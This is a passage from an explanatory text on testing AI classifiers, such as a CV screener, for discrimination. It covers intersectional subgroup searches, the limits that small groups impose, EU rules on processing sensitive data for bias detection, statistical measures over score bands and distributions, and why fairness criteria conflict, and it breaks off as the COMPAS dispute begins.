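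Disparities can also cancel out completely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women, and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it passes a test on either attribute even though it rejects every black woman. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and point out that it can happen by accident.

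Milder versions of that classifier do occur in practice. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common techniques for making classifiers fairer often equalise the results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. A provider that has adjusted its screener for sex and for age separately therefore has a particular reason to check combinations of the two.

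In workshops that the French financial supervisor ACPR held in 2025, Chhun and colleagues found that banks and insurers almost exclusively tested one attribute at a time. Chhun and colleagues see no good theoretical justification for leaving out combinations of attributes. Financial firms usually hold only a few sensitive attributes, so most would have to combine just two or three.

Duong and Conrad defend testing each attribute separately when there are very many subgroups, or when the tester does not consider intersectional discrimination (discrimination on a combination of grounds) important. The first reason is good, but the second is weak because a tester can't know whether the combinations matter before looking at them. 28 missing places are worth knowing about whether or not courts treat a disadvantage on two grounds together as a separate form of discrimination.

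### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

With two attributes, the tester can read every combination from a table, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. If each attribute has two values and a group can be defined by one or more attributes, six attributes give 728 groups, which a computer can check in a moment. Eighteen attributes give about 387 million. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search for the worst-affected groups.

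Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. If a classifier treats some group differently, membership of that group helps to predict its decisions. So the tester trains a second, simple model to guess the decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the simplest case, the classifier accepts half of all applicants, and an uninformed guess is right half the time. If the second model does better, the people it marks as likely acceptances, or the rest, form a group whose selection rate differs from the average. If no model of the chosen kind can do better, there is no such group to find.

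They prove that anyone who can solve the prediction problem can find the unfair group, and vice versa. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can be guaranteed to solve the prediction problem on all data, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well. If the search finds an unfair group, anyone can confirm the unfairness in the data by counting, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group that exists.

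The tester also has to restrict which groups to test. Kearns and colleagues note that every imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong, and that group is useless for a test. They therefore only consider groups that a fairly simple rule can define using protected attributes.

They also weight each gap by the size of the group. For a group g, let α be its share of the population and β the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes if α × β ≤ γ for every group, where γ is the limit the tester has set. In the CV example, the overall rate is 37.6%:

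- For all women, α is 0.40 and β is 0.036, so the product is 0.0144.
- For women over 50, α is 0.10 and β is 0.116, so the product is 0.0116.

By this measure, the result is worse for all women than for women over 50, although the gap for women over 50 is three times as large. The product is proportional to the number of places lost compared with the average, about 29 for all women and 23 for women over 50. The method weights by group size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate accurately, but this makes the product a poor guide to discrimination. If the 2,000 applicants included 20 members of a small minority and the screener rejected all of them, the product would be only 0.0038. A tester who uses this method should also report the gap and the group size separately.

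Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train classifiers. One algorithm proposes a classifier, another looks for the group that classifier treats worst, and the two repeat this until neither can improve. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, this produced classifiers that made useful predictions and had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups.

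FairTest, the tool by Tramèr and colleagues, searches with a decision tree, which repeatedly divides people by one feature at a time. It works as follows:

1. FairTest sets part of the data aside for checking and uses only the rest for the search.
2. It measures how strongly the protected attribute is associated with the output among everyone.
3. It tries dividing the people by each other feature in turn, such as state, age or job, and measures the association within each part. It keeps the division with the highest average association, provided that this exceeds the association before the division.
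4. It repeats this within each part until no division helps, the part becomes too small, or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
5. It measures the association again in the data it set aside, corrects for the number of groups it has examined, and lists the groups in order of strength.

In the CV example, the gap between men and women is 6 points overall, 3.3 points among people under 50, and 14 points among people over 50. The average gap across the two age groups is 8.7 points, which is larger than the overall gap. FairTest would therefore divide by age if it used the gap as its measure, and the older women would appear at the top of the report.

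Tramèr and colleagues tried the tool on a simulation of a real pricing scheme, using US census data. The office supplier Staples had offered online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop, and journalists had found that this disadvantaged people with low incomes. Across 494,436 simulated customers, 6% of both the lower-income and the higher-income group paid the high price, so a test of the whole population would have shown almost no difference. But among white people in California, 8% of those with lower incomes paid the high price (606 of 7,722), compared with 4% of those with higher incomes (691 of 15,810). Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%. The tool also showed that a model for predicting hospital visits made more errors for older patients, especially those with certain existing illnesses, and that an image tagger produced racially offensive labels.

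These results show that the search can find gaps that a global comparison misses. But it can also miss gaps, because it considers only one further division at a time. If a disparity between men and women appears only after dividing by both age and ethnic origin, and neither division reveals anything alone, FairTest stops before finding it. A full table of all combinations would reveal the disparity.

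Both methods require data on the protected attributes. When nobody has recorded them, a tester can instead use bias-aware clustering, which groups people with similar recorded features and looks for clusters where the outputs are unusually unfavourable. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied this method to a risk profile used by DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants. It found such clusters among students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. Aggregate figures from the national statistics office showed that both features were associated with a non-European migration background.

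The clusters matched groups already known to have received unequal treatment, which is a good check on the method. But clustering alone could not have connected them with migration. The tester had to suspect the connection first and then use the outside statistics to find it. Some clusters will also have a harmless explanation. In the CV example, a cluster of mostly rejected applicants might be people without the required degree. Clustering is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it is a poor substitute for comparing protected groups.

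### The cost of small groups

Every additional attribute makes the groups smaller and their rates less certain. The 26% for women over 50 comes from 200 women. If they are a random sample of the women over 50 who might apply, a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time) runs from about 20% to 32%, which is wide but still well below 40%.

If the tester combines all six employment grounds, with just two categories each, there are 64 groups with an average of 31 people in each. The margin for a single group is about 17 points in either direction. Real groups would vary widely in size, so many would have only a few people or none.

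Picking out the largest gap makes this worse. Duong and Conrad explain that measures such as the highest rate minus the lowest are biased upwards when there are many small groups, because chance always puts some group at the top and some group at the bottom. If a screener gave every applicant the same 37.6% chance, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates among 64 groups of 31 people would be about 40 points. With the four groups in the table above, it would be about 5 points.

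Chhun and colleagues recommend setting a minimum group size for each case. They mention the rule of thumb of 30 people but warn that it guarantees nothing. Where groups are too small, they suggest merging them or moving the age brackets, though merging can bring back the problem that combining attributes was meant to solve. If the same screener remains in use, it may be better to pool several rounds of applications.

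They also object, more fundamentally, that if the groups become fine enough, the test compares individuals, and a statistical model cannot treat every individual like the average. For most employers, a reasonable plan is to test each attribute alone, then each pair of attributes for which there are enough people, and to use a search to find groups to test next. A group found only by a search needs to be confirmed on new data.

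### When a tester may use sensitive data

The test needs each person's protected attributes, and data protection law restricts the use of some of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Chhun and colleagues point out that they don't include sex and age, even though discrimination law protects both. The employer in the CV example can therefore test by sex and age under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to use data on ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and, in most cases, disability.

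The AI Act contains one. In its original form, Article 10(5), it was available only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, whose full text appears on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a page that reproduces the amended opening chapter of the Act. Article 4a distinguishes two cases:

- Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10.
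- Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may do so where it is strictly necessary because of biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The article adds that this does not oblige them to look for bias.

The employer that uses the screener can now run its own test by ethnic origin, which the old article did not provide for. Outside researchers and auditors are not on the list, so they would need another legal basis.

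In both cases, six conditions apply. The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose. It must set technical limits on re-use of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It must allow access only to authorised people and document that access. Other parties may not receive or access the data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

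Showing that other data would not do is probably easier for synthetic data than for anonymised data. Synthetic CVs that differ only by name would miss any disparity that comes from the rest of the CV, which seems a strong argument for using real data. Anonymised data may be enough for a basic group test, which needs only each person's attributes and the decision. Kearns and colleagues also designed their search to work without any other features. If someone can supply a properly anonymous table of ethnic origins and decisions, the provider may not need personal data. But someone must first have collected the information, and if a group is small, a row in a supposedly anonymous table may still identify a person.

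The ban on sharing could make testing difficult, because the employer can ask applicants for their ethnic origin, while the provider has the expertise and the duty to test. An employer that collects sensitive data under Article 4a cannot simply send them to the provider. It could run the provider's test itself and return only the totals, if the groups are large enough. Because the data must also be deleted, an employer that wants to repeat the test next year may have to ask for them again.

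### The data protection authorities' objections

The exception was nearly broader. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that processing need only be "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. Two bodies objected: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias can do more harm than the processing, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also harm people. But they wanted four changes:

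- The standard of strict necessity should return, for everyone.
- For systems that are not high-risk, the exception should apply only where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects.
- The preamble should give examples of such systems.
- The text should make clear whether it created a duty to look for bias or merely allowed it.

They got most of what they asked for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, reports that both the Council and the Parliament restored "strictly necessary". The final article rules out a new duty for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, and the preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for permits. The request about serious effects was less successful, because the article lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no minimum for how serious they must be. A company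 with a low-risk system therefore has some room to argue that its test qualifies.

Article 4a does not replace the GDPR. The Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 70*) describes bias detection as a matter of "substantial public interest", which is one of the GDPR's exceptions. According to the EDPB and EDPS, all the GDPR's other conditions still apply, and data protection authorities remain primarily responsible for supervising this processing. A provider may therefore have to justify the same test to two authorities, showing one that it looked hard enough for bias and the other that it did not collect too much data.

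### Estimating ethnic origin from names and addresses

Even when testers are allowed to process data on ethnic origin, many applicants will leave the question blank, especially if they fear that the answer will count against them. A tester can then estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each ethnic group, usually by combining how common their surname is in each group with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. This requires statistics on ethnic origin, which some European countries do not collect. The tester may also need to rely on Article 4a, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can count as sensitive data.

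Duong and Conrad warn that such proxies can be imprecise and can introduce new biases. The effect of simple imprecision is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share a of the people labelled as majority really belong to it, and a share b of those labelled as minority really belong to that. If the mislabelled people have the same selection rate as the rest of their true group, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

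With a = 0.95 and b = 0.80, the factor is 0.75, so a true gap of 6 points appears as 4.5. If the tolerance is 5 points, a screener that should fail would pass. More data will not help, because the error comes from the labels.

When mistakes in assigning people to groups are related to the outcome, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose a screener shortlists 40% of the 100 minority applicants who live in mostly majority neighbourhoods and 30% of the other 300, so the true rate for minority applicants is 32.5%. The rate for majority applicants is 40%, so the true gap is 7.5 points. A tester who relies on addresses counts the first 100 as majority and compares 40% with 30%, a gap of 10 points. Such an overestimate is especially likely when the screener uses the postcode, because the test then partly measures the effect of the postcode, which the tester attributes to ethnic origin.

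An estimated attribute can therefore hide or exaggerate a disparity, and the tester cannot tell which from the estimates alone. The best remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants about their ethnic origin and compare their answers with the estimates, both overall and separately for those the screener accepted and those it rejected. Even a few hundred answers would show roughly how far to trust the measured gap. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside organisation could collect protected attributes from users and run the test for the developer. Applicants might well answer more honestly if the employer never saw their replies, but under Article 4a, the organisation would first need its own legal basis for asking.

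## Dividing the outputs into decisions, score bands or whole distributions

After choosing the groups, a tester has to decide whether and how to divide the outputs. The tester in the CV example has so far only separated the shortlisted applicants from the rest. The tester could also split the score range into several bands and treat each band as a category, or compare the groups' whole score distributions.

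The decision is the natural starting point because it is what affects applicants directly. Someone who misses the shortlist by one point gets no interview, just like someone who misses it by forty. However, the result holds for only one cut-off. An employer knows its own cut-off, but a provider that sells the screener to fifty employers may not know any of theirs.

Score bands make sense when the score affects more than a yes-or-no decision, for example when recruiters phone the highest scorers first. Some scores are used without a cut-off. An insurer may turn a risk score directly into a premium, so *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) compares the whole distribution of scores across groups.

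### The CV example in four bands

Suppose the screener's scores run from 0 to 100 and the tester divides them into four bands of equal width. The employer shortlists everyone in the top two bands.

| Score | Men | Women | Share of men | Share of women | Women's share ÷ men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 120 | 32 | 10% | 4% | 0.40 |
| 50 to under 75 | 360 | 240 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
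| 25 to under 50 | 420 | 328 | 35% | 41% | 1.17 |
| Under 25 | 300 | 200 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

The impact ratio is 0.85 for the shortlist but 0.40 for the top band. The same percentage of men and of women score in the band just above the cut-off, so the whole 6-point gap comes from the top band. Whether that matters depends on how the employer chooses whom to interview. If it interviews everyone on the shortlist, a score of 60 is as good as a score of 90. If it only has time for 152 interviews and starts with the highest scores, 32 of the interviews (21%) go to women, although women are 40% of the applicants.

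A chi-square test checks whether chance could explain such differences. For each combination of group and category, the tester calculates the count E that one would expect if sex made no difference, and compares it with the observed count O:

χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E.

The screener shortlists 37.6% of all applicants, so the expected shortlist has 451.2 men and 300.8 women, while the actual one has 480 and 272. The four terms, one for each combination of sex and outcome, add up to about 7.4. The probability of getting a value at least this large by chance depends on the degrees of freedom, which are (groups − 1) × (categories − 1), or 1 here. That probability is about 0.7%.

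With four bands, the same calculation gives about 27.4 on three degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value at least that large about five times in a million. The top band contributes 22.7 of the 27.4.

However, extra bands make a test less sensitive unless they reveal a difference that the decisions do not. If the screener still shortlisted 272 women, but men and women had the same mix of scores within the shortlist and within the rejected group, the women's counts would be 68, 204, 308 and 220, from the top band down. The chi-square statistic for the four bands would be 7.4, the same as for the decision. But with three degrees of freedom, a value at least that large occurs by chance about 6% of the time, so a tester using the customary 5% level would no longer report a difference.

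The chi-square statistic also ignores the order of the bands, so the tester has to look at each group's share in each band to see which group scores higher. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gap, so twice as many applicants with the same percentages would double it.

### How the choice of bands changes the verdict

The four bands above have equal widths, but the tester could instead put equal numbers of applicants in each band, or base the bands on the steps of the employer's procedure. If the employer interviews people who score 75 or more in the first week, interviews the rest of the shortlist later, and rejects everyone else, there are three bands. The results below assume that scores are evenly spread within each of the original bands.

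| Partition | Top category | Men in it | Women in it | Ratio | χ² (degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 50 or more | 40% | 34% | 0.85 | 7.4 (1) |
| Four bands of equal width | 75 or more | 10% | 4% | 0.40 | 27.4 (3) |
| Four bands of equal counts | Best 500 applicants | 27.4% | 21.4% | 0.78 | 10.8 (3) |
| Three operational bands | 75 or more | 10% | 4% | 0.40 | 25.5 (2) |

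A tester who required a ratio of at least 0.75 in the top category would pass the screener using equal counts and fail the same screener using equal widths. The results differ because the top quarter of applicants combines the 152 people in the highest band with 348 from the band below, where men and women do equally well.

Bands of equal width are easy to explain, but some may contain very few people, and the ratio of 0.40 is already based on only 32 women. Bands with equal counts avoid that problem, but their boundaries change with every new batch of applicants. New York City's cut at the median score creates two bands of this kind. Operational bands seem the best choice where they exist, because people in different bands are treated differently.

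The tester should fix the bands before seeing any results, for the same reason as the age brackets. Merging the top two bands hides the 0.40, and searching for a bad band is just as misleading because it can produce false alarms. If the screener treated men and women identically and the tester checked ten bands one at a time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Recording a tolerance in advance does little to constrain a provider that chooses the bands afterwards.

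If there is no strong reason to prefer one partition, the tester can specify two or three in advance and report them all. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, did this for groups rather than outputs. They compared predicted house prices in more and less polluted parts of Boston, dividing the areas at three pollution levels, and found a significant difference each time. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on the choice of partition.

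### Parity at every cut-off

A tester can avoid choosing bands by comparing the whole distributions. Let F(t) be the share of a group with a score of t or less. At a cut-off of t, the gap between the selection rates of men and women is then |F_men(t) − F_women(t)|. Two common measures summarise this gap over all possible cut-offs:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap: max over t of |F_men(t) − F_women(t)|.
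- The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves: ∫ |F_men(t) − F_women(t)| dt.

The Wasserstein distance is also the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues proved in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) that, for scores between 0 and 1, it equals the average gap in selection rates when every cut-off is equally likely. For yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, both measures equal the ordinary gap in selection rates.

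In the CV example, again with evenly spread scores, the gap is zero up to a cut-off of 25, rises to 6 points at 50, stays there until 75 and falls back to zero at 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is therefore 0.06. The average gap is 3 points, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the distributions are identical, both distances are zero and the selection rates are equal at every cut-off. Jiang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity. Equal rates at one cut-off do not guarantee it, and *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) points out that equal averages do not either. If half the men score 20 and half score 80, while every woman scores 50, both groups average 50, but a cut-off of 60 accepts half the men and no women.

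Parity at every cut-off appeals to a provider that doesn't know which cut-offs its customers will use, but it is a strict requirement because it counts gaps at cut-offs that nobody would use, such as one that shortlists 95% of applicants. A more useful figure is probably the largest gap among the cut-offs that the instructions for use allow.

Checking every cut-off also makes it harder to detect a difference at any one of them. With 1,200 men and 800 women, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level only reports a difference if the largest gap exceeds about 6.2 percentage points. The screener's largest gap is just under that, although its gap at the actual cut-off is clearly significant when tested alone. A tester who knows the cut-off should therefore test there first.

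A different weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the provider squeezes all the scores towards 50, so that 90 becomes 54 and 20 becomes 47. The order of the applicants, the shortlist and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance falls to a tenth of its former value. Replacing each score with the applicant's percentile before measuring prevents this.

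With more than two groups, the tester can again use the largest distance between any two groups instead of an average weighted by group size. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (2022) uses the largest distance.

### Tests that look for the smallest repair

Recent statistical tests use the Wasserstein distance in a less obvious way. Instead of comparing two groups' scores, they ask how much one would have to change the people in the test data for the classifier to count as fair. Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, introduced the method, called Wasserstein projection:

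1. The tester chooses a fairness criterion, such as equal selection rates.
2. A program looks for the smallest total change to people's recorded features that would make the classifier meet the criterion. It may not change anyone's protected attribute or true outcome.
3. The tester multiplies the squared size of this change by the number of people and compares the result with what chance would produce if the classifier were fair. A result in the top 5% counts as evidence of unfairness.

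Taskesen and colleagues counted a classifier as fair if people whose true outcome was positive had the same average score in each group. They ran their test 2,000 times on a simulated classifier that met this criterion. At the 5% level, the test wrongly found unfairness in 4.3% of runs with 500 people, which is close to the intended rate, and in 0.7% of runs with 100 people, which is too conservative.

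They also trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, to predict violent reoffending. Unless they regularised a classifier very strongly, by penalising large weights on its features, the test found unfairness between black and white defendants. Classifiers regularised that strongly were less accurate.

In *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021) built a version of the test that examines decisions instead of average scores, and it still found unfairness under strong regularisation. They explain that regularisation squeezes everyone's score towards the middle, so the averages converge, but leaves most people on the same side of the cut-off. Taskesen and colleagues had warned that a result for scores might not hold for decisions. A system that makes decisions should therefore be judged by the test on decisions.

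In that version, the smallest repair involves people close to the cut-off. To equalise selection rates in the CV example, one could move up 48 women who just missed the shortlist, move down 72 men who just made it, or combine the two. The repair also shows which small differences between applicants produce the gap.

Si and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one designed to be fair, using 1,000 random splits of three datasets. They tested for equal acceptance rates among people whose true outcome was positive. On COMPAS, the test rejected the ordinary classifier every time and the fairer one 16.6% of the time. The figures were 68.4% and 11.6% on heart-rhythm data, and 30.1% and 21.6% on drug-use data. The test evidently distinguishes the two classifiers, but it should reject a perfectly fair one only about 5% of the time, so the fairer method presumably reduced the disparity without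 removing it.

*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to all cut-offs. Its test allows an average gap of up to ε, a tolerance the tester sets, and requires the classifier to reach a minimum level of usefulness. On the same three datasets, stronger regularisation made a finding of unfairness less likely and reduced accuracy. Chen, Tan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but because their criterion averages over all cut-offs, some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from scores being squeezed closer together. Combining the two requirements also makes a failed test hard to interpret, because the classifier may be unfair or not useful enough.

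The version by Li and colleagues handles numerical outputs such as predicted grades, but only compares averages. In simulations, it raised fewer false alarms than a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels to see what chance would produce, and took 2.7 seconds instead of 36. The permutation test was slightly better at finding differences in small samples. On data about Portuguese pupils, all six models they tried predicted statistically significantly different average grades for girls and boys in Portuguese, but none did in mathematics. For one model, the significant difference was 0.07 on a 20-point scale, which is too small to matter.

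There seems to be little reason to use projection on the CV screener. Si and colleagues acknowledge that a standard comparison of two averages can handle two groups and one criterion. Projection is more useful for testing several criteria at once, but it requires a measure of distance between people, and Taskesen and colleagues warn that changing the measure can change the result. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a year of experience changes a CV more than a language certificate does.

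### Guessing the group from the output

In their search, Kearns and colleagues predicted decisions from protected attributes. Another recent approach, the classifier two-sample test, does the reverse. The tester trains a second model to predict people's sex from the screener's outputs, then checks its predictions on people who were not in the training data. If the outputs have the same distribution for men and women, no model can do better than chance.

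*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) measures the second model's success by the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, counting ties as half. If outputs are independent of sex, the AUC is 0.5. Unlike accuracy, the AUC needs no adjustment when the groups differ in size. In the CV example, always guessing that the higher scorer is the man gives an AUC of 0.53. A model given the four score bands can also learn that women are overrepresented between 25 and 50, and reach 0.55.

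For a single score, this adds little to the simpler tests. It is more useful when the output has several parts, such as separate marks for skills, experience and language, because the second model can find differences in how they combine. It also doesn't need true outcomes, which are usually missing when a model scores new people, as Mougan Navarro (2025) stresses in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

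Mougan and colleagues apply the test to explanations of the outputs, using Shapley values, which divide each score into contributions from the person's features. They prove that if these contributions are distributed alike in both groups, the scores are too, but scores can be distributed alike when the contributions are not. For example, men might get most of their points for experience and women for education, with identical totals. Mougan and colleagues call this unequal treatment, which seems too strong. In their own example, the model adds up the same two features in the same way for everyone, and the groups differ only in their features. Such a result is a good reason to ask why the screener weights each feature as it does, but it does not show that the screener applies different rules to men and women.

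### More than two classes, and ranked lists

If a classifier chooses among several classes with a clear order, such as reject, reserve list and interview, the tester can treat them like score bands. Classes such as warehouse, sales and office jobs have no clear order, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has no meaning for them. The chi-square test still works, and so does total variation, one of the measures in *Fairness Through Matching* (2025). Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each class. It gives the share of one group that would have to change class to match the other. For the four bands in the CV example, it is 6%.

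Neither measure shows who is worse off. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, note that judging differences between non-binary outputs requires knowledge of the field. They propose that experts define a function that rates the difference between any two outputs from 0 to 1. To test for discrimination, the experts would also have to decide which job is better, because an impact ratio requires a favourable output.

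A ranked list has no cut-off, so the tester can compare the groups at several depths, ideally those at which recruiters stop reading. If the screener ranked the 2,000 applicants by score, women would hold 21% of the first 152 places and 36% of the first 752. The tester should also analyse each vacancy separately, since fifth place out of ten is a much worse result than fifth out of five hundred.

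The scoring rule behind a ranking is often secret. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a test called CONDOR that needs only the applicants' features, their protected attributes and the final ranking. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the features can explain, then checks whether the remainders are associated. An association suggests that the ranking depends on the protected attribute in a way the recorded features do not explain.

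## Comparing error rates and predictive values

After dividing the outputs, the tester has to choose which rates to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, which Chhun and colleagues sort into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency.

### Three criteria and one screener

Let D be the decision (1 if the applicant is shortlisted, 0 if rejected), Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant is qualified, 0 if not) and G the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | G) is the probability that a member of group G is shortlisted.

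- Independence means that P(D = 1 | G) is the same in every group. The tester compares selection rates.
- Separation means that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) are each the same in every group. The first is the true positive rate, the share of qualified people who get onto the shortlist. The second is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who do.
- Sufficiency means that P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) and P(Y = 1 | D = 0, G) are each the same in every group. The first is the positive predictive value, the share of shortlisted people who are qualified. The second is the share of rejected people who are qualified.

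*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, calls separation "equalized odds". A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates.

| Criterion | Rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Selection rate | 480 / 1,200 = 40% | 272 / 800 = 34% |
| Separation | True positive rate | 420 / 600 = 70% | 224 / 320 = 70% |
| Separation | False positive rate | 60 / 600 = 10% | 48 / 480 = 10% |
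| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value | 420 / 480 = 87.5% | 224 / 272 = 82.4% |
| Sufficiency | Share of rejected people who are qualified | 180 / 720 = 25% | 96 / 528 = 18.2% |

The screener satisfies separation exactly but fails the other two criteria. One failure looks like a bias against women, because they are less likely than men to be shortlisted. The other looks like a bias against men, because shortlisted women are less often qualified than shortlisted men, and rejected men are more often qualified than rejected women.

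For scores, the usual form of sufficiency is calibration within each group. For example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 should be qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still give different predictive values across groups once someone applies a cut-off. In the CV example, 25% of the shortlisted men score 75 or more, compared with 12% of the shortlisted women. Even if men and women with the same score were equally likely to be qualified, a smaller share of the shortlisted women would be qualified, because a larger share of them score close to the cut-off.

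### Why the criteria conflict

The screener would have had to be very different to satisfy all three criteria, because men and women have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, which is 50% for men and 40% for women.

Take independence and separation first. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

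selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

For the screener, that is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percentage points, so the different base rates account for the whole gap. The gap would vanish only if the base rates were equal or if TPR equalled FPR. In the second case, the screener would be as likely to shortlist an unqualified person as a qualified one, so it would do no better than choosing applicants at random.

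Separation and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. For every qualified person on a group's shortlist, there are (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) unqualified people. If PPV is the positive predictive value, this ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same true positive rate and positive predictive value but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the employer wants the predictive value for women to match the men's 87.5% while keeping the women's true positive rate at 70%. The women's false positive rate must then fall from 10% to 6.7%, so the employer would shortlist 32 unqualified women instead of 48.

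That satisfies only half of the criterion, because sufficiency also requires that 25% of the rejected women be qualified, as with the rejected men. If the men's results stay the same, the screener can shortlist only 192 women, 168 of them qualified. The women's selection rate falls to 24%, and their true positive rate to 52.5%. Enforcing sufficiency to make the screener fairer would therefore leave women with 80 fewer places.

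Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold if the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates among the people the screener selects and the people it rejects, weighted by the proportion of the group in each category. Sufficiency requires both outcome rates to be the same across groups, and independence requires the same selection rate, so together they require equal base rates.

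Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that any two of the criteria conflict for scores as well. There are some exceptions:

- If the base rates are equal, all three criteria can hold.
- A perfect classifier satisfies separation and sufficiency, but not independence.
- A classifier that ignores everything relevant can satisfy independence and separation.
- If the tester only compares positive predictive values, a classifier that never selects an unqualified person can pass that comparison and separation.
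- If there are more than two true outcomes, independence and separation can hold together. Suppose a screener shortlists 10% of weak, 40% of adequate and 70% of excellent applicants, whatever their sex. If the men divide 30/40/30 among these levels and the women 20/60/20, both groups have a selection rate of 40%.

Grazioso and colleagues prove that separation and sufficiency conflict for any number of outcome classes, provided that group membership and the true outcome are related. Roughly, the only other condition is that at least one output category contains people with every true outcome.

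Calibrated scores run into the same problem even if the tester only compares averages. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require a score to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups among the qualified (x) and among the unqualified (z). Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × z, or p / (1 − p) = z / (1 − x). Since x and z are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and z = 0). The argument doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores, so it applies equally to a human recruiter.

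Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all their conditions can hold approximately if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorems rule out meeting all the criteria exactly, but they don't require every gap to be large. In the table above, the largest gap on any of the five rates is 6.8 points, so a tester with a tolerance of 7 points would pass the screener on all five.

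### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, software that gives American defendants a score for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years, and counted anyone with a medium or high score as higher risk. These are the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the base rates calculated from its counts:

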